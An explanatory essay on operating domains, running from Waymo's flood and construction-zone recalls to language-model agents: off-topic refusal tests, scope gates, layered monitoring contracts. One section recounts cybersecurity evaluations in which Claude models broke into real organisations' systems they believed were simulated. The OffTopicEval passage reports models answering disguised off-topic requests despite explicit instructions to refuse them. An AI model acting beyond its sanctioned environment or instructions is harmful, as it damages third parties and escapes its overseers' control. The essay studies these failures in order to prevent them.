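The water washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident. The recall report's chronology begins on 20 April and leaves out the earlier incident.

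Waymo describes a defect in which the car, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty, so any explanation of what happened inside the software is an inference.

If Waymo's account is right, detection worked. But the domain was too broad. Waymo excluded these conditions only after the incident, so the car was presumably still within its permitted domain when it reached the water. In that case, a monitor that only compared conditions with the domain's limits would not have raised an alarm.

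It is harder to say why the car kept going. Whether a car can cross water depends mainly on the depth and the current, but a camera shows only the surface. Suppose a car weighs 2 tonnes and has an underside of 8 square metres. When the water is 25 centimetres above the underside, the car displaces 8 × 0.25 = 2 cubic metres of water, which also weigh 2 tonnes. If no water gets in, the car floats, and its tyres can no longer steer or brake it, even if it entered slowly.

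Slowing down helps with many dangers because it shortens the stopping distance. On a flooded road, slowing down helps only if the car then stops before it reaches the water.

The software may have wrongly estimated that the water was shallow enough to cross. Or it may have had no depth estimate and no rule requiring it to stop without one. It may even have treated stopping on a fast road, where another car could hit the robotaxi from behind, as more dangerous than driving through the water. That would explain why the recall covers only faster roads, but it is a guess. A better depth estimate would fix the first problem, while the second needs a rule that treats water of unknown depth as impassable.

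### A smaller operating region

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and revised maps to keep its cars away from places and conditions with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This makes the operating region smaller, but the recall documents do not show any change in what a car does when it meets water.

A robotaxi service gives up less of its operation by excluding combinations of weather and place than by excluding either alone. Suppose 5% of a city's roads flood easily, and heavy rain falls during 2% of hours. If Waymo avoided those roads at all times and also stopped all service in heavy rain, it would lose about 6.9% of all combinations of road and hour. If it avoided those roads only in heavy rain, it would lose 0.1%.

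The smaller region depends on the new assumption that Waymo can predict where and when roads will flood. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that, after the interim remedy, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and the company paused its service there. If the new limits still allowed cars on that street, the prediction was wrong. In May, Waymo also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

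The final remedy was still missing when NHTSA replied to Waymo on 11 May. The letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo said that month that it was working on additional software safeguards. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described the company's response to the recall as tighter weather limits and safeguards in development.

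On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars stopped. One blocked a flooded intersection next to a park and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am. Stopping can keep a car out of deep water, but a car that stops in an intersection blocks other traffic, possibly including an ambulance. Stopping as a fallback therefore needs its own conditions, such as enough warning to stop before the intersection.

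Five days later, at 4 am on 23 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of the forecast, before the storm arrived. It wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". Its operating region there was empty until the service resumed.

### Closed freeway lanes

A flash flood can appear without warning, but road crews plan many closures in advance and mark them with signs and cones. Waymo's cars still drove into some of these closures, and in June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and continue at speed.

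NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), again written by Waymo, describes two groups of incidents. On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

In Phoenix, detection failed, though Waymo could in principle have marked planned closures on its maps rather than relying on cameras alone. For the Bay Area incidents, Waymo reports that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better detector would not have helped a car that recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid another hazard.

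Waymo's remedy covered all of these points. The recall report lists the measures without assigning them to types of failure, so the sorting in this table is an interpretation.

| Point of failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Domain | Restrict freeway driving until the software is ready, and identify planned construction zones better |
| Detection | Improve recognition of construction zones |
| Estimate of what is safe | Give construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards |
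| Response | Slow down when the car may be in a construction zone, and enable more help from remote staff |

Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of taxi services, approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger domain, with more territory and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

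But the incursions continued. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, in which the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies summarises Waymo's next recall filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its markets.

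Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, with the remedy still in development. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, according to Waymo, none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or injury. It also reports that NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. A finished update is therefore weak evidence that a fault is gone until the cars have handled the same condition many times.

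Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November over a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it correctly detected the command and stopped. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The car apparently treated the command as no longer in force once the officer was out of sight, though this too is an inference. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

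### The power cut in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to Waymo cars blocking streets, and the company paused its service. Many cars had sent confirmation requests to remote staff at the same time. Relying on this help means assuming that staff will respond soon, which a car cannot check with its cameras because the response time depends on how many other cars are sending requests.

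An invented example shows how quickly the assumption can fail. A fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff. Each staff member needs 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Normally, each car sends one request an hour, which is about 17 a minute across the fleet, so the staff have time to spare.

When the traffic lights go dark, each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The fleet at first produces 100 requests a minute, and a queue grows until only 400 cars are driving. Those cars produce 40 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can answer. The other 600 cars are stopped, and each waits 15 minutes for an answer. The company would need 50 staff to keep up with 100 requests a minute.

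Each car in this example may behave as its designers intended, stopping and requesting help when its software has low confidence about a situation. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal the problem, because a single car always gets an answer in 30 seconds. The estimate of 20 staff assumed that requests arrive independently, but a power cut makes them arrive together.

Waymo can measure the queue at its offices, which the cars can't detect. It could stop sending cars out when waiting times rise, or tell cars to park before they reach a dark traffic light. A car that can measure only its own waiting time doesn't detect the delay until it is already blocking the road.

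The freeway remedy makes this assumption more important because it gives remote staff a larger part in getting cars out of construction zones. California has since set standards for remote operations personnel, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The new rules also require driverless cars to obey orders to leave or stay out of emergency zones. A car can do so only if the order reaches it. This is another assumption about a supporting service, and a power cut or flood could violate it.

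### Crash rates and rare conditions

Waymo's main evidence for the safety of its cars is their crash record. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that, according to the company's data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as more of its cars took to the road, but the rate can fall even when the number of accidents rises. For example, if the cars drove four times as many miles and had three times as many accidents, the rate would fall by a quarter.

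Over enough miles, an overall rate is good evidence about the total harm a fleet does in its usual mix of conditions. But as with the average for Wiesbrock's imagined train, the overall rate can be low even when the rate in one of those conditions is high. The rarer the condition, the higher its rate can be without raising the overall rate much.

Suppose a fleet drives 170 million miles. In ordinary conditions, it has one serious accident per million miles, compared with five for human drivers. One mile in 100,000 is on a flooded road, where the cars have a serious accident every 100 miles. The 1,700 flooded miles add 17 accidents to the ordinary 170, which raises the overall rate from 1 to 1.1 per million miles. The fleet still looks about 4.5 times safer than human drivers, although its accident rate on flooded roads is 10,000 times its ordinary rate.

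The overall figure puts only a very loose upper limit on the accident rate on flooded roads. Even if all 187 accidents had happened on the 1,700 flooded miles, the rate there would have been about one accident every nine miles.

The average also changes with the weather. If one mile in 1,000 is flooded during a stormy week, the same cars have about 11 accidents per million miles, more than twice the usual human rate. The human rate would probably rise too, so a fair comparison needs figures for people driving in the same storm. If Waymo keeps its cars off the road in storms, its average leaves out some of the hardest miles, which a human average may include. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks, but these can't show how its cars would have done in storms when they were off the road.

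Crash rates also miss dangerous events that don't end in a crash. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anybody adds miles to Waymo's record but no crash. The DMV was counting incursions into places where people were working, so its order is consistent with a low and falling crash rate. To show that its cars are safe around floods and closures, Waymo would need to report how often they encountered a flooded road or closed lane, and how often they drove in.

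## Operating regions for language models and agents

The taxiing aircraft and the robotaxi each have one task, and engineers can describe their surroundings with measurements such as distance, speed and rainfall. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a database, a web browser or a robot arm, can also act in ways its developers never listed.

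### What is missing

Mapping safe and unsafe regions requires axes on which to place each input. A program can turn sentences into lists of numbers and calculate the distances between them, but those distances are a poor guide to consequences. "Take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" differ by one character, yet that difference could kill a patient. "Twice a day" and "every 12 hours" mean the same thing but have no words in common. A method that treats nearby inputs as similar, such as the kernel method, could easily put the 5 mg and 50 mg instructions in the same region.

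The task isn't fixed either. TaxiNet always steers along a centreline, but a general assistant can get a new task with each message. Mapping where the assistant fails at translation therefore reveals little about where it fails at arithmetic.

Finally, there is no agreed failure set equivalent to "more than 8 metres from the centreline". An invented symptom that is harmless in a short story is dangerous in a medical letter. Developers can't define failure as not doing what the system was meant to do, because a system that does exactly that can still harm people. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticises AI developers for confusing safety with doing what the system was meant to do.

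### A domain for discharge letters

Khlaaf proposes assessing each use of a general model separately. Aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general, and she sees no reason for AI to start with the harder, general problem. She extends the operational design domain from driving to all kinds of AI systems, using five categories of attributes.

In an invented example, a hospital's AI assistant reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge letter to the family doctor. A ward doctor corrects the draft and signs it.

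| Category | What it covers | Entries for the letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Health care: letters for adults leaving two medical wards |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, supervises or is affected by the system | The ward doctor, the patient, the family doctor |
| Vector | The parts through which harm can arise or spread | The patient's record, the model, the link to the record system |
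| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might treat worse | Age, disability, language, pregnancy |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Patient data, staff time, the record system |

The second category includes nine possible roles for a "human in the loop". The ward doctor might be there to correct mistakes, to be accountable for them, or to slow the process down. Khlaaf warns that leaving the role vague hides risks. If the hospital relies on the doctor to catch errors but allows only 20 seconds per letter, the doctor can be blamed for errors but will correct very few of them.

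The assessors then look for hazards in each category and grade each one by severity (1 to 4) and frequency (A to E). Suppose one letter in 500 omits a change to a blood-thinning drug. That could be fatal, so the severity is 1. Khlaaf's example of an "occasional" hazard, class C, covers rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so the grade is 1C. At 250 letters a week, the omission would happen about once a fortnight. If a program that compares the letter with the prescribing record catches nine in ten of these omissions, the rate drops to 1 in 5,000 and the grade to 1D. Estimating such frequencies for a language model is the difficult part, and Khlaaf leaves open how to do it.

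The five categories make a good checklist for finding hazards, but they don't yet define an operating region, because "race" and "data" are not conditions that a request can meet or fail. The hospital has to turn the entries into limits, and a program can check only some of those limits.

| Condition | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| The person asking is a doctor on the patient's ward | Yes, from the login and the staff list |
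| The patient is an adult | Yes, from the date of birth |
| All test results are back | Partly, since some tests may not be in the system |
| The request is for a discharge letter | Only by inference from the text |
| The doctor reads the draft before signing | Only indirectly, for example from how long it was open |
| The draft is medically correct | No, apart from items it can compare with the record, such as drug names |
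| Letters are equally good for all groups of patients | Not from one letter, but an audit of many could show it |

It is easy to check who is asking and which record is open, but hard to check conditions that depend on the meaning of a text.

### Recognising requests outside the domain

The simplest way to keep an assistant within its domain is to tell it to refuse everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They set up each model as 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments. They gave these assistants valid questions, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions rewritten by another model to look like part of the job. These are some of the results in English.

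| Model | Valid questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All of these models have newer successors, so the table is better evidence that models differ than of what current models can do. It also shows that a test with undisguised questions can be badly misleading. Qwen-3 did slightly better than GPT-5 on that test.

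Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after each question, telling the model to return to its original instructions. The reminder's effect on valid questions differed between models. With it, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of disguised questions, but its acceptance of valid ones fell to 56.6%.

The operating region also changes during a conversation. Acting as a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 at first refused 69% of disguised questions. After it had answered one, it refused the next one only 3% of the time. A failure rate measured on single questions therefore can't simply be multiplied to get the rate for a whole conversation.

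A separate gate can screen requests before the model answers. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the model's internal activations. It trains a linear classifier on the layer where in-scope and out-of-scope requests are easiest to tell apart. As in the kernel method, conformal calibration sets the threshold, which limits only how often the gate wrongly rejects in-scope requests.

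The researchers tested the gate on Llama 2, an old and small model. With the threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests, the gate rejected no valid requests on four of five tasks. It rejected 18% on the fifth, where the valid requests were 38 kinds of banking query and the out-of-scope ones were 39 other kinds. The Mahalanobis distance, which the German drone's monitor used, would have rejected 83% of valid requests on that task. But the gate's classifier had also been trained on examples of out-of-scope requests, which an operator has only for requests somebody foresaw. The hospital's problem resembles the banking task, because a request for a transfer letter looks much like a request for a discharge letter.

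The gate can also combine evidence from successive requests, as the martingale monitor does with pictures. If it normally rejects at most 5% of requests and the operator bets on a rate of 50%, each rejection multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each acceptance by 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. Two rejections in three requests raise the evidence from 1 to 53, above an alarm threshold of 20. Such an alarm could reveal that a ward had started using the assistant for something else.

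*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which builds a gate using only valid requests, warns that false rejections may fall unevenly on different groups of users. For example, the hospital's gate might wrongly reject requests about patients with translated notes far more often than other requests, and the overall false rejection rate would not show the difference.

Even a perfect gate would establish only that the request belongs to the domain. The letter could still contain the wrong dose.

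### Three layers of contracts

Checking only the request to an agent leaves out the agent's surroundings and the action itself. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three successive checks. Each check has an assume-guarantee contract that holds with some probability, and its guarantee supplies the assumption of the next check.

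Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns these instructions into a plan.

| Layer | Information it uses | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, the rules and the caregiver's permissions | An authorised person made the request | The plan contains only permitted places and actions |
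| Operational | What the sensors show about the surroundings | The plan is permitted | The robot acts only in conditions within its domain |
| Functional | The robot's movements, moment by moment | Conditions are within the domain and speed is limited | The robot doesn't collide or push too hard, and it corrects or stops if it breaks a limit |

The user layer rejects a plan for the robot to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports this to the layers above, which can revise the plan.

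For the letter assistant, the user layer would check that the doctor may see this patient's record, and the operational layer would check that the test results are back. The functional layer is harder to apply here because Bensalem and colleagues describe it in terms of forces, distances and collisions, although they intend the architecture for both robots and agents that use software tools. The nearest equivalent for the letter assistant is probably a rule that blocks individual tool calls, such as opening another patient's record.

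### Adding up the failures

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% for the three layers. In 1,000 runs, that makes 50 + 100 + 80 = 230 failures, so at most 230 runs contain a failure and at least 77% are safe. This bound holds however the failures depend on one another, and the share of safe runs is higher if some failures occur in the same run.

| Overlap between the layers' failures | Runs with a failure, out of 1,000 | Safe runs |
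|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 77.0% |
| As much as independence would produce | 213 | 78.7% |
| As much as possible | 100 | 90.0% |

If each layer's failure rate stays fixed, more overlap between the layers' failures makes the whole system safer, because the failures occur in fewer runs. But Bensalem and colleagues warn in one passage that total risk rises with overlap. That is true only if whatever the layers share also raises their individual failure rates, as a badly flawed language model behind all three might.

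When two checks guard against the same danger, such as two monitors that can each trigger a fallback, overlap between the cases they miss makes the system less safe, because the second check adds nothing in those cases.

The paper also gives a formula that adds the overlap of each pair of layers back to the 77%. With an overlap of 2% per pair, the result is 83%. This is an upper bound on safety, although Bensalem and colleagues call it a lower bound. The formula adds back too much when all three layers fail together. In their example, this happens in 0.4% of runs, so the exact figure is 82.6%. A regulator who relied on the formula would therefore overestimate the system's safety.

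Their preferred calculation measures each layer's success rate only on the runs that passed the earlier layers. With assumed rates of 95%, 94% and 96%, the product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%. This formula is also exact, and its result differs from the 82.6% only because the two calculations assume different amounts of overlap.

The paper presents all of these rates as illustrative. The 10% for the operational layer is loosely based on a result from Lei and colleagues, in which the three main open-weight models failed to refuse 12% of undisguised off-topic questions and about 83% of disguised ones. Recognising an exam question is a different task from the checker's task of recognising a blocked corridor.

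Real rates would be hard to obtain. A language model can produce different plans from the same instruction, and the steps of a run are not independent samples because each depends on the ones before it. Engineers would also have to measure the rates again whenever the model changed.

### Are three layers required?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that any design with fewer than three separately certified layers is inadequate, however well made. The argument has three premises.

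Requiring permission to be settled before an agent observes or does anything makes sense for a robot, because physical actions are often irreversible. A draft letter does no harm until somebody sends it, so a check at that point could be early enough. Permission can also depend on facts the agent has yet to discover. For example, nobody can judge whether "delete the old backups" is acceptable without knowing which files those are. An agent that decides each step after seeing the result of the last also has no complete plan to approve in advance.

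Another premise is that nobody can establish whether the surroundings are suitable without observing them. This is the strongest of the three premises, and the robotaxi that drove into floodwater supports it. But the surroundings can change after the check, so the operational layer has to keep checking while the agent acts. This makes the operational layer less distinct from the functional layer than the argument requires.

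The remaining premise, that only monitoring during movement can establish that the movement is safe, is too strong. Bensalem and colleagues dismiss simulation because errors in the model carry over into the results, and worst-case calculation because it is too cautious to be practical. But engineers can establish something useful in advance, under stated assumptions, by calculating backward reachable tubes or a car's stopping distance. The paper's own main tool for this layer is a control barrier function, which restricts commands to those that keep the system in a safe set. Engineers derive even this function beforehand, from a model of the motion.

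Even if all three premises hold, the proof shows only that the checks have to happen at different times, not that engineers have to build three components. The proof covers each way of merging two layers and concludes that the merged design either violates a premise or "implicitly reconstructs the three-stage structure" inside one component. A single program that made every check at the right time would therefore not be a counterexample, because it would count as three layers under the proof.

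The better argument for separate components is that outsiders can test them one at a time. A single program could log its three verdicts separately, and those logs would be enough to estimate the rates in the formula. But a fault in the program's shared code could affect all three verdicts, and an auditor couldn't easily rule that out.

The number three also depends on which dangers one counts. Bensalem and colleagues accept that agents that exchange messages would need a further check on where each instruction came from. Their argument does imply that a prompt filter can't verify conditions it can't observe.

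### A test environment that was not sealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests of how well its Claude models could break into computer systems, which relied on a false assumption about the models' surroundings. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In six runs, models got into the real systems of three organisations.

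The safety of the tests depended on the assumption that the test environment had no outside connections. The prompt stated this as a fact but could not enforce it. The prompt also made the models less likely to notice if the assumption was false, because it told them to expect a simulation and they mostly interpreted real systems as part of it.

Unlike most conditions on a language model, this one can be measured directly. Before each evaluation, a program inside the environment could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeded, since a connection would disprove the assumption. A failed attempt wouldn't prove the assumption, because another route may be open. A firewall that blocks everything except listed addresses would be a stronger safeguard. During the run, a network monitor could raise an alarm at the first packet sent to an unlisted address.

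Anthropic recommends similar measures, including validating all internet access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time. It adds that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own.

Checking an assumption is much more efficient than looking for the consequences of its being false. A connection test would have taken seconds, whereas a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six affected runs among 141,006.

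### Narrow domains or general assistants

The argument for restricting agents to narrow domains is that nobody can assess a system for every possible use. Khlaaf calls the risks of general models intractable to evaluate without a defined domain, because they have too many applications. In a narrow domain, the hospital can define failure, test the assistant on letters like those it will write, and remove every tool the task doesn't need.

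The case against restricting these systems is that people value them largely for handling requests nobody planned for. A doctor drafting a letter might ask whether two drugs interact. A narrow assistant has to refuse, even if the underlying model would answer well. The doctor may then paste the record into a public chatbot, where none of the hospital's checks apply. Separate assessments cost money, so rare but useful applications might never get one. Restriction can also make a model refuse valid requests, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did with 43% of them after the reminder.

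Narrow instructions don't produce a narrow model anyway. The assistants that answered disguised exam questions had explicit instructions to refuse them.

It is often better to restrict what an agent can do than what people can ask it. Bensalem and colleagues propose a similar "autonomy envelope", which sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it may act before a checkpoint. A program can enforce these limits without understanding any text. The hospital could let doctors ask about anything, but allow the assistant to open only the current patient's record and save only an unsigned draft. A disguised request might then get an irrelevant answer, but it couldn't make the assistant send a letter or expose another patient's data.

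Such limits don't help when the text itself is the danger. A draft letter with the wrong dose can do harm without any further tool if a doctor signs it unread. For the letters, the hospital still needs a narrow domain, tests that cover it, and a check of every dose against the prescribing record.
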